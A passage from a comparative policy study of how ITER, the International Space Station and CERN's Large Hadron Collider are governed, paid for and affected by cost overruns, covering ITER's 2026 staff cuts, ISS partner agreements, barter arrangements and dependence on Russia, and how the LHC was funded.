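By the middle of 2026 the ITER Organization was building faster than planned and running short of money. The most detailed public account, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), is a critical letter from three unions that represent staff of the European Commission and Fusion for Energy, not ITER's own employees. The unions contradict themselves on the length of the new notice period, so some of their details may be unreliable, but they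 cite internal messages by date and often by time to the minute.

According to the unions, Barabaschi told staff on 1 July that the Council had agreed to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, roughly 20 per cent of annual income. Several members, which the unions do not name, were expected to pay less cash between 2026 and 2028.

Europe also has funding problems. The EU cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2021 to 2027 by €1.05 billion, or 18.9 per cent. France reduced its payment for 2024 from €126.6 million to €60 million and is to make up the difference by the end of 2027. At the end of 2025, Fusion for Energy still owed the ITER Organization most or all of €305 million in cash for that year. The debt may just reflect the normal payment schedule, and the cuts were to Fusion for Energy's budget, not ITER's, so this is not proof that Europe caused the shortfall.

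Because the members prefer to pay in kind, a cash shortage is harder to solve. Fusion for Energy has offered to supply up to 16 of the 48 extra gyrotrons if it can pay correspondingly less cash. That would give European firms valuable work but leave the ITER Organization with less cash for salaries and assembly.

To make the savings the Council ordered, managers would defer work on about twenty systems, mostly where the schedule had some slack, and cut 6 to 8 per cent of posts. The deferrals would save roughly €200 million by the end of 2028. ITER had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025 (ITER Organization, 2026), so the cut means about 65 to 87 jobs.

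The job cuts would save an estimated €11 million to €15 million a year, less than a tenth of the shortfall. This estimate is based on the ITER Organization's financial report for 2023, which put employee benefits at €180 million for 1,066 staff, or about €169,000 each. Together, the job cuts and deferred work would cover about half of the shortfall if it lasts until the end of 2028.

The unions' best argument is that the people who know how to do the deferred work are leaving without successors or a handover. Managers say the work can be recovered, possibly before 2029, but Barabaschi reportedly said that his successor, whose appointment he expected at the end of 2027, would decide when to resume it. By then, rehiring and retraining specialists could cost more than the salaries saved.

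The unions also ask whether the ITER Organization needed to dismiss anyone. They cite draft minutes from November 2025 in which Euratom asked for disclosure of unspent funds and unused contingency because the project was underspending its budget. The unions want to know whether managers disclosed this money and considered using it before cutting jobs.

In its press release on the June 2026 meeting, the ITER Organization reported the members' "strong commitment to actively supporting the ITER Project's success" but did not mention the shortfall or the redundancies. The dismissed employees' contracts were due to end on 30 November, four days after the seventh module was installed.

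## The International Space Station: who decides and how partners pay

The United States leads the International Space Station partnership. The station has no equivalent of the ITER Organization, so the US space agency, NASA, coordinates the programme, makes sure the parts fit together and sets the overall safety requirements. The other partners are Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of eleven European governments that counts as one partner and acts through the European Space Agency (ESA).

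President Reagan started the project in January 1984, when he told NASA to build a permanently crewed station within a decade and invited friendly countries to join. The United States, Europe, Japan and Canada signed the first agreements in 1988. New agreements in January 1998 brought in Russia and are the basis of the partnership today.

### Three layers of agreement

The top layer is an Intergovernmental Agreement among all 15 governments, which covers the political commitments and general rights. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces it in full. The second layer is four memoranda of understanding, one between NASA and each other partner, which contain most of the detail on decisions, shares and costs. The lowest layer is the implementing arrangements, which may deal with a single exchange of hardware.

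Negotiators compared this structure to a wheel, with the United States at the hub, the memoranda as spokes and the Intergovernmental Agreement as the rim. The comparison comes from Cline, Finarelli and colleagues (2015), *Structuring Future International Cooperation*, which four agency insiders from the United States, Canada and Europe wrote in about 2002. The structure suited NASA, which could settle the details with one partner at a time. The other partners could raise awkward matters with NASA privately and form coalitions when all the governments negotiated the Intergovernmental Agreement.

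Partners' financial commitments are weaker than at ITER, whose members still owe their construction contributions if they leave. Each Station partner pays for its own responsibilities, subject to its normal funding procedures and the money available. A partner that runs short must consult the others, but has promised only to make its best efforts to find the money.

### Each partner owns what it brings

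Partners own the modules they provide and keep legal jurisdiction over them and over their own citizens anywhere on board. If an American astronaut invents something inside Columbus, the European laboratory, patent law treats the invention as made in Europe.

Separate ownership also reduces the number of joint decisions. When a design question affects only one partner's module and the agreed documents don't cover it, that partner decides alone. Engineers from both sides specify the connection between two modules. ITER's members could not divide the vacuum vessel as fully, because the European and Korean sectors have to form one welded ring.

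The negotiators used the same principle to settle a dispute over military research. The US Department of Defense insisted on being able to use the Station, while Canada, Europe and Japan wanted it used only for peaceful purposes. They agreed that whoever provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. Europe can therefore refuse an American experiment in its Columbus module, but it cannot use this rule to deny the United States the Station's shared electrical power.

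### What happens when the partners disagree

NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) sets up two main boards, both chaired by NASA. The Space Station Control Board handles design, including the order of assembly and the connections between modules. Its chair must try to reach consensus but can decide without it. ESA can then appeal to a committee that it chairs jointly with NASA. Until the appeal is settled, ESA need not apply the decision to its modules, but NASA may apply it to its own.

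The Multilateral Coordination Board handles operations and research. All five agencies have a seat, and if they cannot agree in the time available, NASA's representative may decide. A partner that objects can again delay carrying out the decision on its own modules while the agencies consult. NASA's representative cannot decide political questions, which the partners can settle only through consultation, and the board cannot take away rights granted in the memoranda. In an emergency, if there is no agreed procedure and no time to reach consensus, NASA decides.

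Suppose NASA wants to change the power connection at the port where ESA's Columbus laboratory is to attach, and ESA objects because the change would be expensive. ESA may lawfully leave Columbus as it is, but NASA is also entitled to change the port, which would leave the laboratory without power. ESA's right to refuse therefore gives it much less protection than it appears to.

The partners' shares of the Station carry no votes. Cline and colleagues report that, when they wrote, NASA had rarely needed to decide alone. Consultation may have worked well, or the other partners may have given way because they knew NASA would make the final decision. Cline and colleagues had all worked on the programme for their agencies, so they had some reason to prefer to believe that consultation had worked well.

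### How the partners divide research time and crew places

The 1998 agreement treats laboratories and infrastructure as different kinds of contribution. Europe and Japan supplied laboratories but depended on others for electricity and other essential services. Each therefore keeps 51 per cent of the space in its own laboratory and gives 46.7 per cent to NASA and 2.3 per cent to Canada, which supplied the robotic arm and related equipment. NASA also gives Canada 2.3 per cent of its own laboratory space.

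In return, these four partners share the electricity and crew time left over after the Station's upkeep.

| Partner | Share of spare power and crew time | Share kept of its own laboratory space | Average places in a crew of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 97.7% | 3.06 |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% | 0.51 |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% | 0.33 |
| Canada | 2.3% | no laboratory | 0.09 |
| Russia | keeps what it provides | 100% | 3 |

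The memorandum bases the division on what each partner contributes, and also credits NASA for managing the programme and integrating the parts. It doesn't give a formula, so the exact percentages probably reflect bargaining as well as engineering.

The crew figures come from applying the percentages to the four places that Russia does not hold. If everyone stayed for six months, a Japanese astronaut would fly about once a year, a European every 18 months and a Canadian every five and a half years. The partners balance these places over time, so no single crew has to match the shares.

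The partners split the common costs of running the Station, including mission control, supplies and crew transport, by the same percentages. This discourages a partner from demanding a larger share than it can use. If a partner fails to cover its part of these costs, the others may reduce its allocation. Partners may sell or barter any share they don't need. Each partner also pays to operate its own modules and experiments.

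### European nodes for a Shuttle launch

Europe needed the American Space Shuttle to carry Columbus into orbit but did not want to pay NASA in cash, so in 1997 ESA and NASA agreed to barter. ESA would provide Nodes 2 and 3, modules that connect other parts of the Station, along with freezers, spare parts and software support. In exchange, NASA would launch Columbus and its first experiments.

NASA obtained two modules, the nodes, without paying for them from its Station budget, and ESA spent its money in Europe. Most of the benefit went to Italy, whose firms had received less ESA work than the agency's geographic return rule entitled them to. ESA (1997) expected the node contract to reduce that shortfall significantly.

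Europe also had a direct reason to finish the work. An industry manager quoted in SpaceNews, a trade publication, said that neither the European nor the Japanese laboratory could be attached without Node 2. Birch, the country that could save money by delivering its telescope mirror late, had no such reason to finish on time.

The barter still ran late. ESA had promised Node 2 for the end of 1999 but handed it over in 2003. NASA launched Columbus in February 2008, about five years after the original date, and Node 3 was not ready to leave Turin until 2009, according to ESA's *The European-built Node 3 module is ready to leave Turin* (2009).

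The terms changed along the way, too. ESA's account of its barters describes two amendments, both prompted by NASA's requests for changes to the nodes:

- In 2000 NASA wanted the nodes to take over functions from a planned American living module. ESA accepted the extra work, and NASA took over buying the American equipment for Node 3. ESA thought it had the worse of the exchange financially, but it escaped the risk of rising American prices.
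- In 2002 NASA wanted further changes. ESA no longer had to supply a set of refrigerators for the crew, which saved it money, and NASA gave it some storage equipment and a credit towards astronaut training.

The 2002 settlement also resolved another barter. ESA had offered two Cupolas, small modules with windows, in exchange for Shuttle transport for its experiments. In September 1999 NASA told ESA to drop the second one but left its own obligations almost unchanged, so ESA owed the difference. NASA cancelled that debt almost three years later.

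Cline and colleagues explain that the two sides of a barter need not have equal dollar values, as long as both partners accept the exchange as fair. This makes barters easy to adjust, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to work out what either side paid. ESA acknowledges that bartering also exposes each partner to the other's delays.

### Cargo flights and a spacecraft module for running costs

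NASA and ESA agreed to value Europe's 8.3 per cent share of the common running costs at about €150 million a year, SpaceNews reported in 2016. ESA first paid its share with the Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo ship. Its five flights delivered more than 31,500 kilograms of supplies and repeatedly raised the Station's orbit, according to ESA's *Europe's supply spacecraft* (2018).

Those flights covered Europe's dues until the middle of 2017. If the agencies used the same annual value from 2008, when Columbus arrived, the flights covered about €1.4 billion in total. NASA received transport that it would otherwise have had to find elsewhere, and European firms built the cargo ships and the rockets that launched them.

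ESA decided not to build a sixth cargo ship and instead offered to supply the service module for Orion, NASA's spacecraft for journeys beyond Earth orbit. The module provides Orion's propulsion, electricity, air and water. In 2014 ESA valued the programme at €470 million, roughly three years of dues, and the first module was to cover Europe's obligations through 2020. Berthe, Over and colleagues describe in *Orion European Service Module (ESM) development, integration and qualification status* how Airbus, which had built the cargo ships, became the main contractor. Europe thus kept its access to the Station, kept its engineers employed and gained a part in later exploration.

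The agencies tied this barter to cost more closely than they had the exchange of nodes. A second service module would be almost identical to the first and therefore cheaper to make, so SpaceNews expected that ESA would have to add something else to cover its Station dues for the next few years. In early 2017 the agencies agreed on a second module anyway. Europe is now interested in the arrangement for more than paying its dues. In November 2026 Aviation Week's *Europe Plans More European Service Module Purchases* reported that ESA wanted to order more modules to deepen its cooperation with the United States.

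### How Russia broke the critical-path rule

NASA at first followed its usual rule of keeping the critical path under its own control, so the Station would still have been usable if Europe or Japan had dropped out. It made an early exception for Canada, whose robotic arm was essential for assembly.

By 1993 the United States could no longer keep to this rule. In June the House of Representatives kept the project's funding by a single vote, 216 to 215. The Clinton administration wanted to use Russia's hardware and experience to reduce American costs, and it also wanted the diplomatic benefits of working with Russia. A year later the House voted to fund the redesigned project, which now included Russia, by a margin of more than a hundred votes. Logsdon and Millar (2001), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight*, credit Russia's participation with increasing support in Congress.

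Members of Congress tried to keep Russia off the critical path, but the new plan depended on Russia for the first living quarters, the engines that kept the Station in orbit, and the Soyuz craft in which the crew could escape. Russia's contributions probably allowed people to live on board sooner than an American station would have, and they gave Russia a strong position in the negotiations.

Russia used that position to keep full use of its own laboratories and power, half the places in the early three-person crews, and a control centre in Moscow that shares command of the Station with Houston. It also stayed out of the percentage system for running costs, partly because negotiators could not agree what its services were worth while its economy was moving away from central planning. Russia instead covered its share with hardware and services, an arrangement the negotiators called "keep what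 you bring".

The other partners then wanted changes of their own. The governments had hoped to make only a few amendments to the 1988 agreements, but the renegotiation took about as long as the original talks. Europe and Japan later took on essential parts as well. In 2016 a NASA official said of Orion that "we do not fly without the service module". Europe supplies that module, which put it in a position that NASA had once reserved for itself.

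### The price of having a leader

The partners objected to American control from the start. After three days of talks in Paris during the first negotiations, ESA's head of international programmes complained that there had been "no evolution in the U.S. position" on how to manage the Station, Marsh reported in *U.S., Europe Still Far Apart After Talks on Space Station*.

The partners' later complaints were mostly about changes NASA made to its own part of the project. NASA redesigned the Station in 1993 and replaced four main contractors with one in 1994, which imposed costs and new management arrangements on the partners. In August 2002 it told ESA that it had already cancelled the X-38, a prototype for an escape craft to which Europe was contributing, and that it would also end their agreement. ESA had hoped the prototype would lead to another barter.

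The escape craft mattered because the 1998 agreements made it a condition for increasing the crew from three to seven. A small crew spends much of its time on maintenance and has little left for research. The United States could therefore reduce the value of the European and Japanese laboratories without changing any partner's percentage. At the time, the other partners called its cuts to the Station unacceptable.

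In return, the partners got a project on which, under the memorandum, work generally continues while the agencies argue about a decision, although a partner may hold off on its own modules. For example, NASA could drop the second Cupola in 1999 and settle the account in 2002. At ITER, by contrast, such arguments delayed the design changes themselves until the reserve fund existed.

The Station still took almost 15 years to get from Reagan's announcement to the launch of its first module in November 1998. NASA could break a deadlock among the partners, but the other partners could not stop the US government from changing its plans. Cline and colleagues blame annual American budgets for savings that raised the total cost. Having a lead partner probably made individual decisions faster, but it also tied everyone's schedule to one country's politics.

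## The International Space Station: cost growth and dependence on Russia

In February 1984, a month after President Reagan announced the Space Station, NASA's Administrator told a congressional committee that it would cost "approximately 8 billion dollars". GAO later quoted this estimate in a review of the programme's rising costs. By 2001 the estimated construction cost had passed $30 billion, excluding Shuttle launches and anything NASA had spent before the 1994 financial year.

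### From $8 billion to more than $30 billion

NASA redesigned the Station so often that its cost estimates rarely cover the same design. Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *NASA's Cost Estimates For The U.S. Portion of the Space Station*. "Cash" means that each year's spending is in that year's prices, using forecast inflation for future years. None of the estimates includes the cost of running the finished Station.

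| Date | Estimate | Prices | Shuttle launches included? | What NASA planned to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $8 billion | 1984 | no | a base for eight people and two uncrewed platforms |
| April 1987 | $16 billion | 1984 | no | much the same, in two phases |
| December 1990 | $38.3 billion | cash | yes | the first phase only |
| March 1991 | $30 billion | cash | yes | a smaller base for four people |
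| November 1993 | $17.4 billion | cash | no | a new design with Russia, for six people |
| February 2000 | $24.1–26.4 billion | cash | no | the 1993 programme |
| March 2001 | $22–23 billion | cash | no | a reduced version, probably for three people |
| Late 2001 | more than $30 billion | cash | no | the 1993 programme without the cuts |

The clearest measure of the early cost growth is GAO's comparison of the 1984 and 1991 estimates in constant 1984 dollars. The direct American cost had risen by 54 per cent, from $8 billion to $12.3 billion, for a somewhat less capable station. NASA had halved the crew, shortened the American modules from 44 feet to 27, moved one of the two uncrewed platforms to another office's budget and postponed the other indefinitely.

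Foreign partners account for little of this cost growth, because Russia had not yet joined and Europe, Japan and Canada were paying for their own equipment. NASA attributed the redesigns mostly to rising costs and tight budgets, along with the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Some short-term savings also raised the total cost, as when NASA split the programme into two phases in 1987.

By 1993 Congress had provided $11.4 billion for the Station, then called *Freedom*. Most of that money went on designing and redesigning it, and NASA had launched nothing, according to *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress (Smith 2005). When NASA disclosed another $1 billion of cost growth early that year, President Clinton gave it 90 days to find a cheaper design. The House of Representatives spared the project by one vote in June. Smith counts 22 failed attempts to end the programme through NASA's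 funding bills between 1991 and 2000.

Most of the difference between the $30 billion for *Freedom* and the new estimate of $17.4 billion came from accounting. The new figure left out Shuttle launches and the $11.4 billion Congress had already provided. Adding back the $11.4 billion brings the total to $28.8 billion, still without launch costs. NASA said that three quarters of the new design came from *Freedom*.

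Costs then rose again. In April 1998 an independent team led by Jay Chabrow concluded that construction could cost $24.7 billion. NASA rejected the figure, but its own estimates reached it within two years. In 2000 Congress set a legal limit of $25 billion on development, with another $5 billion for certain contingencies.

In 2000 NASA expected the Station's remaining construction to cost about $8 billion. By June 2001 it needed $4.8 billion more, a 60 per cent increase for work that was supposed to be well understood. A review that autumn found a further $366 million in costs. NASA said its managers had underestimated how complex the Station would be to build and operate. GAO blamed NASA's habit of managing to each year's budget, which had led it to miss signs that costs would grow.

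The Bush administration refused to provide more money. NASA cancelled an American propulsion module, put off the living quarters and escape craft, and cut the planned research budget by 37.5 per cent over five years. The estimate of $22 billion to $23 billion was therefore for a much less capable station. The overrun had already reduced research funding once, when NASA moved at least $460 million from research to construction between 1996 and 1998.

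### What the totals leave out

Shuttle flights were the largest cost left out of the construction estimate. NASA's budget for 2001 put them at $14.1 billion up to the end of assembly and $19 billion afterwards. Adding those flights, civil servants' pay during assembly and the cost of later operations brought the total from 1994 onwards to between $72 billion and $77 billion, about three times that estimate.

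Even that total depended on how NASA priced a Shuttle flight. NASA wanted to charge the Station $84 million per flight, the extra cost of flying once more. GAO's *Cost to Operate After Assembly is Uncertain* used $435 million, an average that spreads the Shuttle's fixed costs over all its flights. At five flights a year, the difference adds up to almost $1.8 billion annually. NASA's figure is the right one for deciding whether to add a flight, but GAO's is better for judging the whole programme because the Station was one of the main reasons to keep the Shuttle fleet.

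GAO's *Space Station* (1995) estimated that designing, launching and operating the Station through 2012 would cost the United States about $94 billion. Three years later, GAO raised the estimate to $95.6 billion.

These figures cover only American costs. Smith puts the expected spending of Europe, Japan and Canada at about $11 billion, although the partners' separate figures add up to nearly $12 billion at the exchange rates Smith gives. Nobody had a reliable figure for Russia. Most totals for the Station are therefore too low, and adding Russia's spending at Russian wages would still understate what the same work would have cost elsewhere.

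### The savings that Russia was supposed to bring

By 1993 Russia had agreed to sell India advanced rocket engines and the knowledge to make them, and the Clinton administration wanted to stop the transfer of knowledge. Russia said changing the contract would cost it $400 million. The agreement that brought Russia into the Station included $400 million in American payments for space cooperation, and Russia agreed at the same time to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime. By 1998 the United States had paid Russia about $800 million for Station-related work.

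Officials also said the partnership with Russia would save money and time, at first claiming $4 billion and two years. They later reduced the claim to $2 billion and one year, and in April 1994 NASA told Congress to expect savings of $1.5 billion and 15 months. GAO calculated that same year that working with Russia would cost NASA $1.8 billion, which would offset nearly all of the claimed $2 billion saving. In 1998 a NASA official conceded that the partnership had added $1 billion to the cost.

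NASA reached its estimate of $17.4 billion by taking a $19.4 billion design and subtracting the $2 billion it expected Russia's help to save. If Russia instead added $1 billion, the estimate was $3 billion too low for that reason alone, which is roughly a quarter of the cost growth between 1993 and 2001. The rest of the growth came mainly from NASA's own programme.

Much of the trouble with Russia concerned Zvezda, the module with the first living quarters and the engines. Russia had built an earlier module, Zarya, on time or nearly so, with NASA's money. Zvezda was the first module that Russia had to fund itself, and its government was short of money. Zvezda reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late, and the first long-term crew could not move in until November.

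NASA paid for a backup to Zvezda as well as for the delay. It began building an Interim Control Module, a temporary substitute for Zvezda's engines, in case Zvezda came even later or failed at launch. In 1997, Congress let NASA move $200 million from other parts of its budget to cover this module and the delay. NASA also planned a propulsion module, which it cancelled in 2001. GAO's *International Space Station* (1998) lists Zvezda's lateness among the causes of cost growth, alongside overspending by the American prime contractor and a more expensive escape craft.

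Russia was only one source of delay. In 1993 NASA planned to finish assembly in June 2002. By the end of the Clinton administration the date had slipped to April 2006, and the loss of a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 delayed assembly further.

### How Soyuz kept the Station occupied

In February 2003 the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew. NASA grounded the fleet for 30 months, which stopped assembly of the station. Crews depended entirely on Russia's Soyuz, which carries three people, and Progress, which carries cargo. The partners reduced the crew from three to two because Progress could not replace the Shuttle's much larger deliveries.

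Even a crew of two was hard to supply. Late in 2004 the crew had to eat less because food was running low. A Progress ship arrived that December, but American and Russian managers said the crew would have had to come home early if it had failed to dock.

An all-American station served only by the Shuttle would probably have stood empty for more than two years, and nobody knew how long the Station could survive without people to repair it. Russia's participation therefore gave the Station's partners a second way to reach it when the Shuttle failed, a benefit mostly absent from the 1993 arguments over savings.

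Under a 1996 agreement, Russia owed NASA the free use of 11 Soyuz spacecraft to bring American crews home, and the last of them was due back in April 2006. After that, Russia could sell the seats to anyone. But a US law passed in 2000 barred NASA from paying Russia for Station work unless the President certified that Russia's space agency was not helping Iran build missiles or weapons of mass destruction. Congress loosened the ban in 2005 so that NASA could buy seats.

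The United States then chose to become more dependent on Russia. President Bush had decided in 2004 to retire the Shuttle in 2010, years before its replacement would be ready. Smith warned in 2005 that once Congress lifted the ban, Russia could charge whatever it liked. After the Shuttle stopped flying in 2011, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russia's Soyuz until SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying them in 2020. Between 2006 and 2020 NASA spent nearly $4 billion on about 70 Soyuz seats for its own and its partners' astronauts. The price of a round trip rose from about $21 million to more than $80 million.

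Not all of this should be counted as a cost of the partnership. NASA would have had to pay someone to carry its astronauts, and no provider other than Russia was available. Prices rose mainly because NASA retired one vehicle before the next was ready.

### Threats to leave, and why Russia stayed

Russian officials tried to use this dependence in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and the United States imposed sanctions. Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans try sending their astronauts into orbit with a trampoline, and said that Russia would not extend the Station's life beyond 2020. Russia kept selling the seats and later agreed to an extension.

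The threats became more serious in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, asked publicly who would prevent the Station from falling on the United States or Europe. In July NASA and Roscosmos nevertheless signed an agreement to exchange seats, with Russians flying on American spacecraft and Americans on Soyuz, as reported in Protothema's *NASA, Russian Space Agency Roscosmos Sign Deal to Share Space Station Flights* (2022). Eleven days later Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave the project after 2024, but it did not leave.

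The Station's engineering probably restrained both governments more than their agreements did. Air drag slowly lowers the orbit, and Russian engines and Progress ships raise it again. American solar arrays supply much of the electricity on the Russian side, and American gyroscopes normally control the Station's orientation. Each segment needs its own trained crew, so at least one Russian and one American must be on board at all times.

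The seat exchange protects that minimum. If either country had to ground its spacecraft, the other could still carry someone from both. Neither side pays the other, so NASA doesn't have to negotiate a price, and Russia has a reason to keep flying its own people on Crew Dragon. The exchange survived the worst period in relations between the two governments since the Cold War. In *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), the trade site SpacePolicyOnline.com reported that the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, had agreed to continue it until the Station retires.

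### A leaking tunnel and a damaged launch pad

The same dependence means neither country can ignore a fault on the other's side. Since 2019 air has leaked through cracks in a short tunnel between Zvezda and a docking port for cargo ships. The loss grew from 0.2 pounds a day (about 0.1 kilograms) to 3.7 pounds (1.7 kilograms) in April 2024, according to *Top 'safety risk' for the ISS is a leak* (2024), before repairs reduced it by about a third. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) called the cracks and leaks a top safety risk.

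NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the station's leaks had stopped. At the beginning of June they returned at about two pounds a day, and Roscosmos decided on a more drastic repair. Ars Technica's *Russia appears set to address long-term, serious space station cracks* reports that Roscosmos first proposed to drill into the damaged area without showing NASA an analysis of why this would work. NASA officials threatened to send their astronauts to Crew Dragon in spacesuits as a public sign of disagreement, but one official said the Russians "didn't care."

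On the morning of 5 June the cosmonauts prepared to saw off a bracket so they could reach a suspected leak. NASA judged that the method could endanger the structure and ordered five of the seven people on board, including one Russian, to shelter in Crew Dragon. Roscosmos then paused the work and later applied more sealant.

NASA could move people to safety, but it could not take over the repair of a module that Russia owns and controls. In an old station with a shared air supply, separate ownership exposes NASA to a repair it considers dangerous. The agencies had agreed in August 2025 to keep the tunnel at lower pressure when nobody was using it, but crews did not always do so, according to ISS Tracker's *ISS module cracking still unresolved despite stopping air leaks*. By July 2026 the agencies still disagreed about how serious the cracks were.

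Russia also came close to losing its route to the Station. In late November 2025 a Soyuz carrying two Russians and an American took off safely from Site 31 at Baikonur, the spaceport in Kazakhstan that Russia leases. But a large platform beneath the rocket, which ground crews had not properly secured, crashed into the trench below. The accident closed Russia's main launch pad for crews and cargo and delayed Progress flights.

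Repairs to the launch pad at Baikonur's Site 31 took only months. In July 2026 a crewed Soyuz stood there again, and Jared Isaacman became the first head of NASA in eight years to visit Baikonur, according to CP24's *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for US-Russian crew launch* (2026). The rocket took the American Anil Menon and two cosmonauts to the Station on 14 July. NASA had reason to care about the pad because Crew Dragon was the only American spacecraft regularly carrying crews to the Station.

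### When the Station will come down

All five partners now plan to operate the Station through 2030. The United States announced that date in 2021, Europe and Japan accepted it in 2022, and Canada followed in 2023. Russia had promised to stay only through 2028 until Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov met NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman at Baikonur in July 2026.

Those two extra years matter for disposing of the Station safely. According to GAO (2026), NASA expects it to start descending in early to mid-2028 through a combination of natural drag and engine burns on the Russian side. In mid-2029 NASA plans to launch the US Deorbit Vehicle, a modified Dragon spacecraft that SpaceX is building under a contract worth up to $843 million. The vehicle is to push the Station into a remote part of the ocean at the end of 2030 or early in 2031. Although the United States is buying its own deorbit vehicle,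 it still expects Russia's help with the first part of the descent.

NASA will decide in 2027 whether to keep to this plan or extend the Station's life again. The agency spends about $3 billion a year on the Station, some 60 per cent of it on transporting crews and cargo. It wants to replace the Station with commercial stations, where it would be one of several customers. GAO doubts that the replacements will be ready in time. NASA's major projects have typically taken a little over five years from the start of development to launch, and at that pace a company starting in 2026 would be ready in 2031.

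The Senate's commerce committee has unanimously approved a bill that would keep the Station until 2032 and forbid NASA to start bringing it down until a commercial station is working. NASA officials think the main structure could last into the late 2030s, but their completed analysis covers only the period to 2028, and suppliers may stop making spare parts. The NASA Office of Inspector General had earlier recommended that NASA deal with the risks from the cracks before agreeing to any extension, and NASA only partly accepted the recommendation.

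Congress cannot extend the whole Station's operation by itself. The other partners would have to agree to keep it running past 2030, according to heise online's *NASA under pressure over private space station, ISS operation may last longer*. Russia took about four years longer than Europe and Japan to accept the current end date.

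## CERN and the Large Hadron Collider: one laboratory paid for in cash

CERN's members pay for their laboratory mainly in cash, and a single organisation spends it. The laboratory's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a ring of superconducting magnets, 27 kilometres around, in which beams of protons collide at almost the speed of light. When the LHC went about a third over budget in 2001, CERN's managers took money and engineers from other experiments, borrowed, and finished the machine. ITER's managers have far less freedom, because they receive mostly parts and have little money to move around when something goes wrong.

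### Who pays and who decides

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) ties each member's contribution to its average net national income over three years. According to CERN, the 25 members owe a total of CHF 1,232 million in 2026. Germany pays 20.4 per cent of that, the United Kingdom 15.1, France 13.0 and Italy 9.6. Because a formula sets the shares, the members don't have to renegotiate them for each new machine. They can still make exceptions, and they gave Germany a discount after reunification.

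Each member has one vote in the Council, CERN's governing body, which decides most questions by simple majority. Approving the annual budget takes two thirds of the members voting, and appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes two thirds of all members. All members must agree on only a few decisions, such as admitting a new member or amending the Convention. At ITER, all members must agree on the total budget and the choice of Director-General.

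Each member has one vote, so many small contributors could outvote the few that provide most of the money. In 1994 the Council therefore added a second test for the main financial decisions. Under the current rules (CERN, 2022), a budget also needs the support of members that provide 70 per cent of the contributions, and abstentions count as votes against. At the 2026 shares, if every member attends, Germany cannot block a budget alone but can with the United Kingdom, France or Italy.

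The Director-General runs one staff, mostly on one site, and that staff deals with suppliers directly rather than through domestic agencies. Herwig Schopper, who led CERN from 1981 to 1988, explains in *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) that the Council fixes the total budget and then interferes very little. Managers can move money from construction to operation, which some national parliaments would never allow.

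On paper, CERN's income is less secure than ITER's. A member can generally leave at the end of the financial year following the one in which it gives notice, as Spain once did. Majority voting also matters less for the largest decisions. From 1981 the Council treated each new collider as part of a basic programme in which every member had to take part, so any member could block a collider by voting against it.

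### A tunnel for two machines

The LHC occupies a tunnel that CERN dug in the 1980s for an earlier machine, the Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP). CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* (1994) reports that planners saw in 1977 that the tunnel would make more economic sense if a second machine could use it later. LEP needed a ring of only 20 to 22 kilometres, according to Schopper, but CERN built one of 27 kilometres to suit a future proton collider. The longer route ran through about five kilometres of bad rock under the Jura mountains, where water broke in and delayed LEP by about a year.

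By the time the Council considered the LHC, CERN had already paid for the tunnel and dealt with most of the geological risk. CERN also reused cooling plants, assembly halls and a chain of older accelerators that bring the protons up to speed. The LHC budget included only the additional spending.

### Approval on a shrinking budget

Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who became Director-General in 1994, put the cost of the machine at CHF 2,230 million in 1993 prices, excluding staff pay, and expected to start commissioning it in 2002. CERN reported that reviewers thought there were enough potential savings "to avoid need of contingency".

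In June 1994 Germany and the United Kingdom withheld their approval of the LHC. The main obstacle, according to Hansard (1994), was whether the host states, France and Switzerland, would make an additional contribution. They then offered voluntary payments, which *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà, 1995) put at about CHF 200 million. The Council approved the project by consensus that December.

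Under the conditions CERN (1994) announced, contributions would not rise for three years, and planners were to assume increases of 1 per cent a year after that, against inflation of 2 per cent. CERN's budget would therefore shrink slightly each year in real terms, and it expected to cut its staff from 3,000 to 2,300 within a decade. To manage without outside money, it would initially leave out a third of the main magnets, so the LHC would start at reduced energy in 2004 and reach full energy by 2008.

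Contributions from non-member states made it unnecessary to build the collider in two stages. The United States had cancelled its own Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, so American physicists needed somewhere else to work. By December 1996, CERN (1996) listed contributions from Japan, India, Canada and Russia (whose cooperation agreement has since lapsed), along with a planned American package of $530 million for the accelerator and detectors. The CERN Council decided to build the whole machine at once and start it in 2005.

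At the same meeting the Council cut CERN's income. Germany had demanded an 8.5 per cent reduction in its own subscription, according to Times Higher Education's *Collider on cash course* (1996). Luciano Maiani, who became President of the Council the next month, recalls in *The LHC Timeline* (2017) that the United Kingdom joined Germany, and that Italy and others would accept a cut only if it applied to everyone. The Council reduced all contributions by 7.5 per cent in 1997, rising to 9.3 per cent from 2001. It left the LHC's own funding intact and let CERN spread the payments until 2008.

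Maiani adds that CERN and the Americans had explicitly agreed that US money would improve the project, not save the members money. CERN's formula determines how the members divide the bill but not its size, and one large payer had managed to reduce the bill for everybody.

### The overrun of 2001

In September 2001 CERN's managers disclosed that the LHC would cost CHF 850 million more than its budget of CHF 2.6 billion, an increase of 33 per cent. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) itemises most of it:

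| Cause | Extra cost (CHF million) |
|---|---|
| Magnet assembly | 180 |
| Unplanned magnet prototypes | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing | 120 |
| Digging the cavern for the CMS detector | 70 |
| Shortfall in money from non-members | 50 |
| Higher CERN contribution to the detectors | 50 |
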